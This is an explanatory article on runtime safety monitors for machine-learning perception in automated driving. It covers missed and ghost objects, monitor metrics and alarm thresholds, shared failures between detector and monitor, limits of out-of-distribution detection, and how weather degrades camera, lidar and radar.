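# Runtime safety monitors for machine-learning perception in automated driving: what they detect and what they miss

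## How driving perception fails and what a runtime monitor does

An automated vehicle finds the cars, people and signs around it with machine-learning models. These programs, mostly neural networks, learn their task from labelled examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote, and they make mistakes. A runtime monitor is an additional mechanism that checks, while the vehicle drives, whether a model's output is reliable enough to act on, and raises an alarm if it is not. The alarm starts a fallback, in which the vehicle slows, stops, switches to another sensor or calls for a human.

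Safety monitors are older than self-driving cars. Traditional ones check the system's decisions and often rely on its knowledge of its surroundings being correct, as *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) points out. A robot can compare its braking distance with the distance a laser measures to the nearest obstacle, but it has no comparably simple rule for checking whether a patch of pixels contains a cyclist.

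### From camera frame to brake

A camera frame reaches the software as a grid of pixel values, and a neural network called an object detector turns the grid into a list of candidate objects. Each candidate has a bounding box that marks its position, a class label such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score. Developers choose a threshold, and the detector reports only the candidates that score above it. Raising the threshold removes some false detections but also discards some real objects. No threshold is inherently correct, and published choices differ. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, chose 0.695 for a network that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft, while Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous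 Driving*, ran three driving detectors at 0.1.

The tracker then links detections in successive frames, so that boxes in consecutive frames count as the same car, with a speed and a heading. One common method, the Kalman filter, predicts where each object should be if it keeps its velocity, then corrects the prediction with the new detection. Tracking reduces the effect of an isolated bad frame, but it can also make a mistake persist for many frames.

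The planner predicts where the tracked objects will go and chooses a path and speed, which the controller turns into steering and braking. The perception component is everything that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. Perception errors are hard to correct later because the planner has only this description to work from. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* that a planner cannot reliably avoid an obstacle that perception missed or misplaced unless it drives so cautiously that performance suffers.

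Some newer systems train perception and planning together as one "end-to-end" network. Many of these still produce detections and tracks as intermediate outputs, and the quality of those detections still matters. When Liao and colleagues retrained one such system, SparseDrive, to locate the near side of each object more accurately, its collision rate fell by nearly 30%.

### Missed objects and ghost objects

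A misperception is any wrong output of the perception component. It is either a missed object, which is a real object with no matching output, or a ghost object, which is an output with no matching real object. Researchers must choose what counts as a match. Kaul and colleagues required the reported centre to lie within 2 metres of the true one. Under that rule, a car reported 2.1 metres off counts as missed and its misplaced box counts as a ghost, even though a planner might cope well with the error.

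Standard accuracy scores treat all misses alike. Kaul and colleagues note that failing to report a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers a detector's score as much as failing to report a car 10 metres straight ahead. The first miss would not change how the vehicle drives. They illustrate the second kind with recorded driving data in which a detector that combined camera and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) failed for about 16 seconds to report a vehicle almost directly ahead in the same lane. Avoiding a collision would have taken moderate braking of up to 2.4 m/s². In the recording both vehicles slowed to a halt, but a planner relying on that detector would have had no detected vehicle there to brake for.

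In their ghost example, which lasted longer, a tracker followed a non-existent object about 20 to 25 metres ahead for 19 seconds while the vehicle travelled at about 8 m/s. The braking demand never exceeded 1.6 m/s² in any single frame, but over the whole episode it added up to an unnecessary speed loss of 7.2 m/s (26 km/h). Such braking is a nuisance on an empty road but may cause a collision if a lorry is close behind.

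Reports from public roads also show that the harm from braking for nothing depends greatly on the vehicle and the traffic around it. Owners of 2021–2022 Teslas complained of losing 10 to 20 mph at highway speed with no vehicle ahead, according to *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds*. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, closed its inquiry into these 695,000 cars in June 2026, and its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) lists no crashes and no injuries. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* describes an earlier federal inquiry into false braking on Freightliner and Western Star heavy trucks, with 24 reports of a crash, 13 of an alleged injury and one of a death. However, emergency braking does not always use machine learning, and a sudden slowdown does not prove that the software reported an object that wasn't there.

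Only a small share of misperceptions are hazardous, meaning that they could lead to harm in the situation in which they occur. Across two large sets of recorded drives, Kaul and colleagues found that 65% to 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. The remaining share probably overstates how many were dangerous, because their collision check ignored lanes. In one of the two datasets, roughly 90% of the missed cars ranked as critical were not in the vehicle's path. A monitor could therefore catch most errors and still miss the hazardous ones.

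### Why testing beforehand is not enough

Ferreira and colleagues give several reasons why testing a perception model until it is good enough does not remove the need for a runtime monitor.

Developers use machine learning for perception because nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like in pixels, so there is no complete specification against which to prove the model correct. The possible inputs are also far too many to test. Even for a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, there are about 10^24,000 possible images. Almost none of them look like roads, but those that do are still too numerous to cover, and any dataset contains few examples of rare situations. Engineers also cannot easily trace why a network gave a particular answer, which makes it hard to justify conclusions about cases they have not tested from those they have.

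A network can also be overconfident, giving a high score to a wrong answer, so the confidence score alone does not separate good outputs from bad ones. Networks can even be wrong about the data they were trained on. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) examined an image classifier that misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images.

Offline testing is useful for estimating the average error rate in conditions like those tested. It cannot show whether perception is failing on the frame the vehicle is currently processing, which is what a runtime monitor is meant to detect.

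### Four outcomes, and two meanings of "false negative"

A runtime monitor can check the image before it reaches the detector, read the detector's internal activity, or check the finished boxes and scores for implausible sizes and flickering objects. It can also compare the detector's output with data from a different sensor. In every case, the monitor has no ground truth to check against and has to infer errors from indirect signs, so it can be right or wrong both when it raises an alarm and when it stays silent.

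| | Perception output is wrong | Perception output is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor raises an alarm | Caught error | False alarm |
| Monitor stays silent | Missed error | Correct silence |

If the monitor misses an error, the hazard remains, while false alarms make the vehicle less useful. Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost quantify this trade-off. Detecting an error also does not correct it; for example, an alarm after a missed pedestrian does not give the pedestrian's location.

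Researchers use "false negative" for mistakes of both the detector and the monitor, which can be confusing. If the detector overlooks a pedestrian, that is a false negative of the detector. The monitor scores a true positive if it raises an alarm, and adds a false negative of its own if it doesn't. If the detector reports a car that isn't there, that is a false positive of the detector, but a monitor that raises no alarm has again produced a false negative. Dario and colleagues count a whole image as wrong if it contains either kind of detector error, so their monitor's false negatives include images where the detector's only fault was a false positive. It is clearer to call the detector's false negative a *missed object* and the monitor's a *missed error*.

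### Three questions a monitor can answer

Researchers in system safety and in machine learning developed monitors mostly separately and built them to detect different things. Dario and colleagues classify these monitors by the question each is used to answer. Their test case is an aircraft, but the scheme applies just as well to a car.

One kind of monitor checks whether the vehicle is inside its operational design domain (ODD), the stated set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as road type, weather, light and speed. For the landing aircraft, the ODD includes clear daylight, a fully visible runway and a position within a defined approach cone. The monitor usually compares sensor readings with fixed rules, which makes it comparatively easy to verify, and it can do this before the network processes the image.

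An input that does not resemble the training data is out-of-distribution (OOD). It may differ in the form of the image, such as unusual brightness or noise, or in its content. For example, a dog crossing the road is new to a model trained on a street dataset with no category for dogs, and a pedestrian detector trained in summer may struggle with winter coats.

*Will this particular model fail on this input?* Guérin and colleagues give this question an exact form. Let f(x) be the model's answer for input x, and Ω(x) the correct answer. The model's scope is the set of inputs on which the two agree:

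D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

An input outside that set is out-of-model-scope (OMS), and a perfect monitor raises an alarm for exactly those inputs. The scope is specific to each model, so a retrained network needs a different ideal monitor. Object detection outputs are never exact, so for them "agree" has to mean "close enough to be acceptable". Computing the scope on the road would require the correct answer, which the vehicle doesn't have, so real monitors look for signs of failure instead.

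Papers use these labels differently. Many published "OOD detectors" use the network's internal activity or outputs. Dario and colleagues classify all of these as out-of-model-scope (OMS) detectors, arguing that an anomaly there may come from the input or from the model's error in processing it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses "out-of-model-scope" more narrowly, for inputs that fail to activate the internal features the model's prediction normally relies on.

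It would be convenient if the three questions had the same answer. They don't:

- *Like the training data, but outside the ODD.* When Dario and colleagues checked the 12,212 training images of a public runway dataset against their ODD, only about 64% were inside it. They removed the rest before training.
- *Inside the ODD, but unlike the training data.* The dog may well cross on a dry road in good light, with every stated condition met.
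- *Unlike the training data, but correctly recognised.* Guérin and colleagues brightened pictures step by step. At the strongest setting the classifier was right only 38% of the time, yet it still recognised a washed-out cat as a cat. At a milder setting it was right 80% of the time, against 94% on the originals, and it is anyone's guess whether those pictures should count as OOD.
- *Like the training data, but wrongly recognised.* The 127 misread training pictures are the clearest case.

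The last group is the worrying one because a monitor that looks only for unfamiliar inputs is not designed to detect it. Guérin and colleagues measured the effect by simulating an OOD detector that always identified correctly whether a picture came from the training distribution. Even with pictures of entirely new kinds of object, the most favourable case, this detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most of the experiments. It missed more with blurred, brightened or maliciously altered pictures. The percentage does not carry over to driving, because the experiments used small everyday pictures and not road scenes, but resemblance to the training data is an imperfect proxy for correctness there too.

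Dario and colleagues keep all three questions, even though the third might seem to make the first two redundant. They put the monitors in series, with the ODD and input checks before the network and the OMS check after it. One reason is that whatever disturbs the network can also disturb a monitor that reads its internal activity. If the vehicle leaves its ODD but the detector is still right, an alarm from the ODD check counts as false, although a safety engineer would probably want it.

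### What happens after the alarm

The mildest fallback is to improve the perception output, either by using a backup sensor or, if the cause is known, by correcting the image, for instance by removing haze. The vehicle can also slow down, which gives it more time to react and shortens the braking distance. The stronger options are to stop or to hand control to a human. Ferreira and colleagues warn that a handover is hazardous when the situation calls for a fast reaction, and that an emergency stop on a motorway is hazardous too.

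*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a design called Perception Simplex, in which a simple lidar algorithm provides a second sensor channel beside the machine-learning system and overrides that system on detecting a critical obstacle it missed. Under stated conditions, the algorithm is certain to detect any obstacle of height y at distance x if y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. The height needed for certain detection increases with distance, and this sets a maximum speed at which the guarantee against collision holds. The only override is a full stop, however, and the design can slow the vehicle considerably even when the machine-learning system has made no mistake. Bansal and colleagues propose a less abrupt response, in which the safety layer first sends the constraint back and asks for a new plan, then imposes its own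 safe action only if the new plan also violates the constraint.

The right fallback depends on who is driving. In a driver-assistance system, the human is the fallback whether or not an alarm sounds. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, a report by the US transport accident investigator NTSB, explains that the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and detects hazards. It covers two crashes in 2024 in which Ford cars using the BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles at highway speed, killing three people in total. *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026) reports that neither the drivers nor the system braked or steered away. It adds that one driver was probably distracted by a navigation screen, that the other was intoxicated and using a phone, and that the equipment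 meant to detect inattention did not catch their glances away from the road. A perception alarm in such a car therefore relies on a person who may not be looking, and at 108 km/h the car travels 30 metres for every second that person takes to respond.

Some systems allow the driver to look away until the vehicle issues a takeover request. The request has to come early enough for the driver to put down a book, understand the scene and take the wheel, so a monitor that detects an error only as it happens is of little use for the handover.

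In a driverless vehicle, the monitor's alarm goes to the software, which must bring the vehicle to safety by itself. The software can react within a fraction of a second and does not get distracted. But there is no driver to notice an error the monitor misses or to override a false alarm by pressing the accelerator, and a needless stop can leave the vehicle stopped in moving traffic.

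## Measuring a monitor: safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

A monitor that raised an alarm on every frame would never miss an error, but it would also keep the vehicle from driving. Evaluating a monitor therefore requires measuring both safety and lost service. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) defines three measures. Safety gain (SG) is the hazard that adding the monitor removes, residual hazard (RH) is the hazard that remains with the monitor in place, and availability cost (AC) is the mission performance lost because of the monitor.

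### From consequences to three numbers

The definitions start from what happens on the road after a perception output. Suppose the perception model f processes an input x and the vehicle acts on the result. The world then passes through states z₁, z₂ and so on, until the drive ends at z_T. Each state gets two scores. The safety reward r_S is high while the vehicle drives normally and very low if it hits someone. The mission reward r_M measures progress, for instance 1 while the car is moving and 0 while it stands still. Adding up each score over the rest of the drive gives the safety return S and the mission return M:

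S_f(x) = r_S(z₁) + r_S(z₂) + … + r_S(z_T)

M_f(x) = r_M(z₁) + r_M(z₂) + … + r_M(z_T)

A monitor m changes both sums, because an alarm changes what the vehicle does next. Call the returns with the monitor S_fm and M_fm, and let S_Ω be the safety return under ideal perception, which always gives the correct answer Ω(x). If p(x) describes how often each input occurs within the ODD, the three metrics are:

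SG = ∫ p(x) [S_fm(x) − S_f(x)] dx

RH = ∫ p(x) [S_Ω(x) − S_fm(x)] dx

AC = ∫ p(x) [M_f(x) − M_fm(x)] dx

Adding the first two lines cancels S_fm:

SG + RH = ∫ p(x) [S_Ω(x) − S_f(x)] dx

The right-hand side is the hazard of the unmonitored system and does not depend on m. The monitor therefore only divides a fixed amount of hazard into a part it removes and a part it leaves, so SG and RH give the same ranking for two monitors on the same detector. The rankings may differ across detectors, since a monitor can have a large SG simply because its detector is poor.

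SG can also be negative, meaning that RH is larger than the original hazard. This happens when the fallback is more dangerous than the errors it responds to, as with a needless emergency stop in front of a lorry. Guerin and colleagues encountered this problem with a drone that picks an emergency landing site from a camera image. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when they counted the unsafe sites it rejected, but only about a third when they considered where the drone would finally land, because rejecting a good site sometimes left the drone with nothing better.

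Nobody can compute these integrals for a real vehicle. The future course of each drive is unknown, and so is the correct answer for most inputs. Researchers instead take n labelled examples, choose a rule that approximates the returns (marked with a hat), and average:

SG ≈ (1/n) Σ [Ŝ_fm(xᵢ) − Ŝ_f(xᵢ)]

RH ≈ (1/n) Σ [Ŝ_Ω(xᵢ) − Ŝ_fm(xᵢ)]

AC ≈ (1/n) Σ [M̂_f(xᵢ) − M̂_fm(xᵢ)]

These estimates assume that the examples represent the ODD and that the rule reflects real consequences. Each assumption needs separate justification, and the results hold only for the model and ODD tested.

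### When every error counts the same

The simplest rule gives a frame a safety return of 0 if it contains a missed error and 1 otherwise. It gives a mission return of 0 for a false alarm and 1 otherwise. Without a monitor, every wrong frame scores 0 for safety, and with one, only the missed errors do. The three estimates then become simple counts:

SG = caught errors / n

RH = missed errors / n

AC = false alarms / n

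SG, RH and AC can be converted into the usual measures of a yes-or-no test using e, the share of frames on which the detector is wrong. SG/e is the recall, the share of errors the monitor catches, and RH/e is the miss rate. AC/(1 − e) is the false-alarm rate, the share of correct frames the monitor flags.

In an example with 10,000 frames, the detector gets 200 wrong. The monitor catches 140 of these and misses 60, so its recall is 70%. It also raises false alarms on 490 (5%) of the 9,800 correct frames. As fractions of all frames, the safety gain is 0.014, the residual hazard is 0.006 and the availability cost is 0.049. The safety gain and residual hazard add up to the detector's error rate, 0.02. Of the monitor's 630 alarms, 140 (22%) are true.

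A monitor can have a positive SG without detecting errors any better than chance. One that flagged 5% of frames at random would catch about 10 of the 200 errors and score an SG of 0.001. Its recall would equal its false-alarm rate, so it is worth comparing the two rates for any published result. To demonstrate their metrics, Guerin and colleagues tested two simple monitors on a small image classifier, using test pictures with altered brightness. SG and RH were 0.184 and 0.140 for one monitor, and 0.074 and 0.251 for the other. Both pairs add up to the same hazard, apart from rounding, as the identity requires. The second monitor's AC was 0.154, which works out to flagging about 23% of the wrong answers and about 23% of the right ones, no better than random alarms.

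Counting all errors equally also ignores the difference between hazardous and harmless misperceptions, which the general formulas can capture by giving each error its own hazard. Suppose only 20 of the 200 wrong frames are hazardous, and the monitor catches 5 of those along with 135 harmless ones. It still catches 70% of all errors, but it removes only 25% of the hazard. If every alarm slows the car, the 135 alarms on harmless errors also reduce availability, and AC rises from 0.049 to 0.0625. Scoring whole drives can change the results even more. In a simulated pedestrian test by Guerin and colleagues, AC was far higher than a count of frames suggested.

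### A better detector makes the same monitor look worse

Now suppose engineers improve the detector until it gets only 20 of the 10,000 frames wrong, while the monitor keeps its 70% recall and 5% false-alarm rate.

| | 200 wrong frames | 20 wrong frames |
|---|---|---|
| Caught errors | 140 | 14 |
| Missed errors | 60 | 6 |
| False alarms | 490 | 499 |
| SG | 0.014 | 0.0014 |
| RH | 0.006 | 0.0006 |
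| AC | 0.049 | 0.0499 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 22% | 3% |

The vehicle is much safer, with a tenth of the residual hazard. The monitor is as good at its task as before, yet about 97 of every 100 alarms are now false. With recall r and false-alarm rate a, the share of true alarms is

e·r / (e·r + (1 − e)·a)

As e shrinks, the first term in the denominator shrinks with it, but the second hardly changes, because false alarms come from correct frames and almost all frames are correct. To get back to 22%, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%, which is a tenfold improvement, the same as the detector's.

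The share of alarms that are true is therefore hard to interpret unless the underlying error rate is known. If researchers add many failures to a test set, this share can be much higher than it would be on an ordinary drive, even when recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same.

### From frames to hours and metres

A false-alarm rate that seems small per frame can make a car undriveable if the car brakes at every false alarm. At 10 frames per second, a camera delivers 36,000 frames an hour, so a 5% false-alarm rate produces about 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds.

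A common way to reduce false alarms is to react only after several flagged frames in a row. If false alarms occurred independently in each frame, requiring two in a row would leave about 90 triggers an hour, three would leave four or five, and five would leave roughly one every 90 hours. In practice they aren't independent, because frames a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same scene. If the 1,800 flagged frames came from 36 five-second spells of low sun, for example, the system would still react to every spell under the five-frame rule, only later.

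The rule can also suppress true alarms. A monitor that independently flags each wrong frame with 70% probability flags all five frames of a half-second error only 17% of the time. Requiring any three of the last five frames raises this to 84% but, under the same independence assumption, lets through about 42 false triggers an hour. Longer errors give the monitor more chances to raise an alarm, and a miss like the 16-second one that Kaul and colleagues found would leave plenty of time to trigger under either rule.

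Waiting for several frames also lengthens the stopping distance. Five frames take about half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres. Braking hard from that speed, at 7 m/s², takes about 14 metres, so the wait increases the stopping distance by about half. At motorway speed, the car travels about twice as far during the same wait. The number of frames to require therefore depends on the car's speed and the detector's range.

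### Where to set the alarm threshold

Most monitors produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be to raise an alarm. Suppose engineers can convert the score into a probability p that the current output is wrong. Let a missed error cost C_miss and a false alarm cost C_false, and assume for now that the other two outcomes cost nothing. Silence then has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and an alarm costs (1 − p) × C_false on average. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

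p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a missed error is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the monitor should raise an alarm whenever the probability of an error is at least 1%. Alarms right at this threshold will be false 99 times out of 100, and raising them is still correct. So a low share of true alarms does not prove that the threshold is badly set.

Given the same costs, the monitor as a whole is worth having if SG × C_miss exceeds AC × C_false. In the first example, a missed error has to cost more than 3.5 times as much as a false alarm, and with the better detector about 36 times as much.

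A caught error can still lead to harm, since the fallback may come too late or cause harm of its own. If C_caught measures this harm, the denominator becomes C_false + C_miss − C_caught and the threshold rises. If the fallback prevents nothing, C_caught equals C_miss, the threshold is 1, and the monitor should never raise an alarm.

The threshold on p depends only on costs, but the threshold on the monitor's raw score also depends on the detector. Let L be the number of times more likely a given score is on a wrong frame than on a correct one. By Bayes' rule, p/(1 − p) = L × e/(1 − e), so the alarm pays when

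L > (C_false / C_miss) × (1 − e)/e

When the detector's error rate e falls from 2% to 0.2%, the likelihood ratio L needed to justify an alarm rises about tenfold. A monitor that keeps its old threshold after the detector improves will raise alarms on evidence that is now too weak. In fog the error rate rises, so a threshold set on clear days is too strict.

Research on *selective prediction* studies the same trade-off, but the model itself may decline to answer when its confidence is below a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. In the first example, the monitor leaves 9,370 frames unflagged, and the detector is wrong on 60 of them. Coverage is therefore 93.7%, and selective risk is 0.64%, compared with 2% for the detector alone. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve.

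Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, prefer what they call generalized risk, the probability that an answer is both wrong and accepted. This is selective risk multiplied by coverage, and it equals RH when all errors count equally. On a plot of generalized risk against coverage, the slope at any point is the error probability of the next frame to be accepted. Expected loss is lowest where that slope equals C_false / (C_false + C_miss), the threshold derived above.

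Traub and colleagues show that comparing methods by averaging selective risk across all thresholds gives too much weight to errors the model makes with high confidence. When they averaged generalized risk instead, the ranking of 13 confidence scores changed substantially on five of six datasets. Both averages still omit something a vehicle needs, because selective prediction, as Guerin and colleagues object, cannot express the harm a wrong rejection can do. Rejecting a frame may make a car stop suddenly.

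### When the detector and the monitor fail together

Multiplying the detector's error rate by a separately measured miss rate for the monitor gives a correct estimate of the residual hazard only if the miss rate was measured on the errors that this detector makes, in the same proportions. *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) analyses the general case of a primary program and a checker that looks for its failures. In that paper, "coverage" means the probability that the checker flags a failure, given that one has occurred. The selective-prediction literature uses the term differently.

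Let θ(x) be the probability that the primary fails on input x, and C(x) the probability that the checker flags a failure there. Averaging over inputs gives

P(undetected failure) = E[θ] × (1 − E[C]) − cov(θ, C)

The first term, the simple product, equals the true risk only when the covariance is zero. If the checker is weakest on the inputs where the primary fails most, the covariance is negative and the true risk is higher than the product.

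In the running example, suppose that 9,000 of the 10,000 frames are clear and 1,000 have strong glare, and that each group contains 100 of the 200 errors. The monitor catches 90 errors in the clear frames and 50 in the glare. Weighting these detection rates of 90% and 50% by the number of frames gives an average of 86%, which predicts 28 missed errors, but the monitor misses 60. The covariance here is −0.0032, and subtracting it from the estimate of 0.0028 gives the true RH of 0.006. Popov and Strigini warn against this way of averaging. They add that the sign of the covariance is not known in advance, so the estimate is not a safe upper bound.

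A detector and its monitor can easily share blind spots. If they use the same camera, glare removes the same information from both, and if they were trained on the same images, neither has seen the rare situations missing from those images. Giving the monitor a separate sensor helps, but it doesn't make failures independent, since heavy rain can degrade a camera and a lidar together.

Coverage therefore depends on the primary's faults and the mix of inputs as well as on the monitor. Popov and Strigini show that a change in either the faults or the inputs could in principle move coverage anywhere between 0 and 1. They also point out that repairing a bug can make the whole system worse if the monitor was already catching that bug's failures and the repair introduces a new bug that the monitor cannot catch.

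*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) reports this effect in simulated driving. The researchers paired successive versions of a neural network that drove the car with an unchanging lidar monitor that could trigger emergency braking. Between the second and fifth versions, the crash rate without the monitor fell from 0.50 to 0.29 per kilometre in the default traffic. The monitor's coverage also fell, from 76% to 57%, because the remaining crashes were harder for it to prevent. As a result, with the monitor active, the vehicle crashed slightly more often under the fifth version than under the second. With twice as many other vehicles, the fifth version had 26% fewer crashes than the second without the monitor, but 18% more with it.

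These cars were extremely unsafe, and Terrosi and colleagues present the numbers only to show that the effect can occur. Their monitor watched for imminent collisions and did not check perception outputs, but the same arithmetic applies to a perception monitor. In the table above, the better detector's monitor keeps 70% recall. This is an assumption that would need testing after each retraining.

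Littlewood and Rushby (2010), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, avoid the covariance for designs in which one of the two channels is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may plausibly contain no faults. If the complex channel fails on a share P₁ of demands, and the simple one has a probability P₂ of being imperfect, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most P₁ × P₂. This bound needs no covariance term because a perfect channel never fails, whatever the other one does. The argument does not help a monitor that is itself a neural network, because such a monitor could not plausibly be faultless. A fixed geometric rule on lidar data, like the one in Perception Simplex, is a better candidate, though being faultless would only mean that it meets its specification. It could still miss an obstacle below the height that it guarantees to detect.

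### Limits on detecting unfamiliar inputs

A further difficulty for monitors that look for out-of-distribution inputs is that developers have examples of familiar inputs but cannot collect examples of every kind of unfamiliar input. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines when such a detector can succeed. It defines the task as learnable if some algorithm, given more and more familiar data, gets as close as desired to the best available rule for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

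The task is not learnable if those combinations are unrestricted. When the two kinds of data overlap, so that the same image could come from either source, the best verdict depends on how common unfamiliar images are, and the training data contain no information about that. Fang and colleagues also prove that, for broad classes of models, the task remains unlearnable even when the two kinds never overlap. A finite set of training images leaves gaps where unfamiliar images may lie.

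Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the second result. They showed that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar data does not guarantee that detection is learnable, even with no restriction on the model and no limit fixed in advance on the number of samples. They also found conditions under which detection is learnable, and gave algorithms for them. For example, it is learnable if a minimum distance separates the two kinds of data, or if they do not overlap and one of them has a smooth probability density, without abrupt jumps.

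The theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every kind of unfamiliar input, but they don't show that a particular monitor will fail on a particular road. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Their positive results apply best to images that differ clearly from the training data in both content and style. Many driving hazards instead develop gradually, as when dusk falls or drizzle turns into heavy rain, with no gap between familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

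### Calibrating the miss rate

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) shows how to tune a warning system so that it is guaranteed to miss no more than a chosen share of dangerous situations. The guarantee covers only errors like those already seen.

For a perception monitor the procedure would work as follows. Engineers collect 99 frames on which the detector was wrong and rank them by how suspicious the monitor found them. If the next wrong frame arises in the same way as these, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the enlarged ranking. The engineers set the threshold so that only a frame in one of the five least suspicious places passes without an alarm. The chance of missing the next error is then 5%. For N collected examples and a setting ε, Luo and colleagues prove that the miss rate is at most

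ε + 1/(N + 1)

The second term accounts for having few examples. For a target of 5%, a system with 19 examples or fewer has to raise an alarm every time, and about 30 are enough for useful results. A target of 0.1% needs about 1,000. That is still relatively few, because the number needed grows with 1/ε, rather than with 1/ε² as in the standard statistical approach.

The proof holds for any score, even a useless one, because it places no limit on false alarms. Luo and colleagues showed this with a robot gripper that warns when it is about to drop an object. With a good score and a target of 5%, the system missed 5% of the failures and raised false alarms on 11% of the successful grasps. When they replaced the score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within its bound, but the false-alarm rate rose to 90% or more.

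On two sets of recorded drives, their system warned when another road user was about to come too close. With only about 50 to 70 dangerous examples for tuning, the miss rate stayed within the bound, and on one dataset the false-alarm rate was well below 1%. This task was easier than monitoring perception because the system used the datasets' labelled positions of other road users.

The bound assumes *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the old examples and the new one is equally likely. Successive frames of one drive are too alike to serve as separate examples, so Luo and colleagues took one trajectory from each scene. The bound depends only on the dangerous examples, so it still holds if dangerous situations become more or less frequent. But if the kinds of error change because the car has moved to another city or engineers have retrained the detector, the bound does not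 apply again until the engineers collect new examples.

Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only the average miss rate. A monitor could miss 1% of errors in clear weather and 41% in fog and still meet a 5% target if only a tenth of the errors occurred in fog. Misses may also cluster. Luo and colleagues note that this matters little to an individual driver, who may never face more than one such situation, but much more to the operator of a large fleet. Fog over a city, for example, may cause the monitors in every car there to miss more errors at the same time.

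## How weather, light and sensor faults degrade perception

Weather, darkness and dirt change the signal that reaches a vehicle's sensors, and faults inside the sensors can corrupt it further. The effect on perception depends on the sensor, the object being detected and the severity of the condition or fault. The measured effects of "fog" alone range from no loss of accuracy to almost complete failure.

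### What each sensor loses

A camera depends on light that has travelled from the object through the air and the lens. Fog droplets scatter some of that light away and scatter daylight into the camera, which lays a grey veil over the scene. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset, uses the standard model of this effect to add fog to clear images. The brightness I of a pixel is

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), where t = e^(−βd)

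Here J is the brightness without fog, A is the brightness of the fog itself, d is the distance to the object and β measures the fog's density. Contrast falls exponentially with distance. If visibility is 50 metres (β = 0.06 per metre), an object 10 metres away keeps 55% of its contrast, and one 40 metres away keeps 9%.

Glare from a low sun can wash out part of a camera's image, and at night the camera collects too little light. Raindrops on the lens bend the light and hide whatever is behind them. Brophy, Mullins and colleagues (2025) note in *Analysis of the Impact of Rain on Perception in Automated Vehicle Applications* that rain also changes how pedestrians look, because they put up hoods and umbrellas.

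Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness doesn't affect it, but its laser pulse crosses the fog twice. The returning power falls by a factor of e^(−2αR) at range R, where α corresponds to β. In the same 50-metre fog, an object 40 metres away returns less than 1% of the power it would return in clear air. If droplets near the sensor reflect more light than the object does, the lidar records a point at the droplets, so fog can hide a car and add false points closer to the sensor. Rain and snow have similar effects, according to *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026), and so does spray from other vehicles.

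Radar waves are about 4 millimetres long, much larger than a fog droplet, so they pass through fog with little loss. Raindrops are big enough to produce echoes. In indoor rain tests, *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (2024) kept only recurring radar detections to filter out these echoes. Radar's main weaknesses, which have little to do with weather, are low spatial resolution, clutter (unwanted echoes from the surroundings) and reflections off surfaces that can produce ghost objects.

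Sensor faults also degrade perception. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts their causes into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. Examples include dead camera pixels, an ageing laser that shortens a lidar's range and a misaligned radar. A monitor has to deal with both equipment faults, covered by the safety standard ISO 26262, and hazards that arise while the equipment works as designed, covered by ISO 21448, such as fog obscuring a working camera's view. Possenti and colleagues also released software that adds 94 fault symptoms to recorded sensor data. Their examples show how the data change, but not how many objects a detector then misses.

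### Camera detectors in real bad weather

Most benchmarks score a detector by its average precision (AP). Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. A reported box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box sufficiently. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the confidence threshold varies, and is given on a scale of 0 to 1 or 0 to 100.

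Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors only on clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large collection of dashboard-camera images. They then tested them on ACDC, a set of real images taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. YOLO11m, the most accurate of the five on clear images, had an AP of 0.68 there. Its score fell by these percentages:

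| | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the four classes | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Cars | 1% | 6% | 0% | 22% |
| People | 10% | 24% | 10% | 35% |
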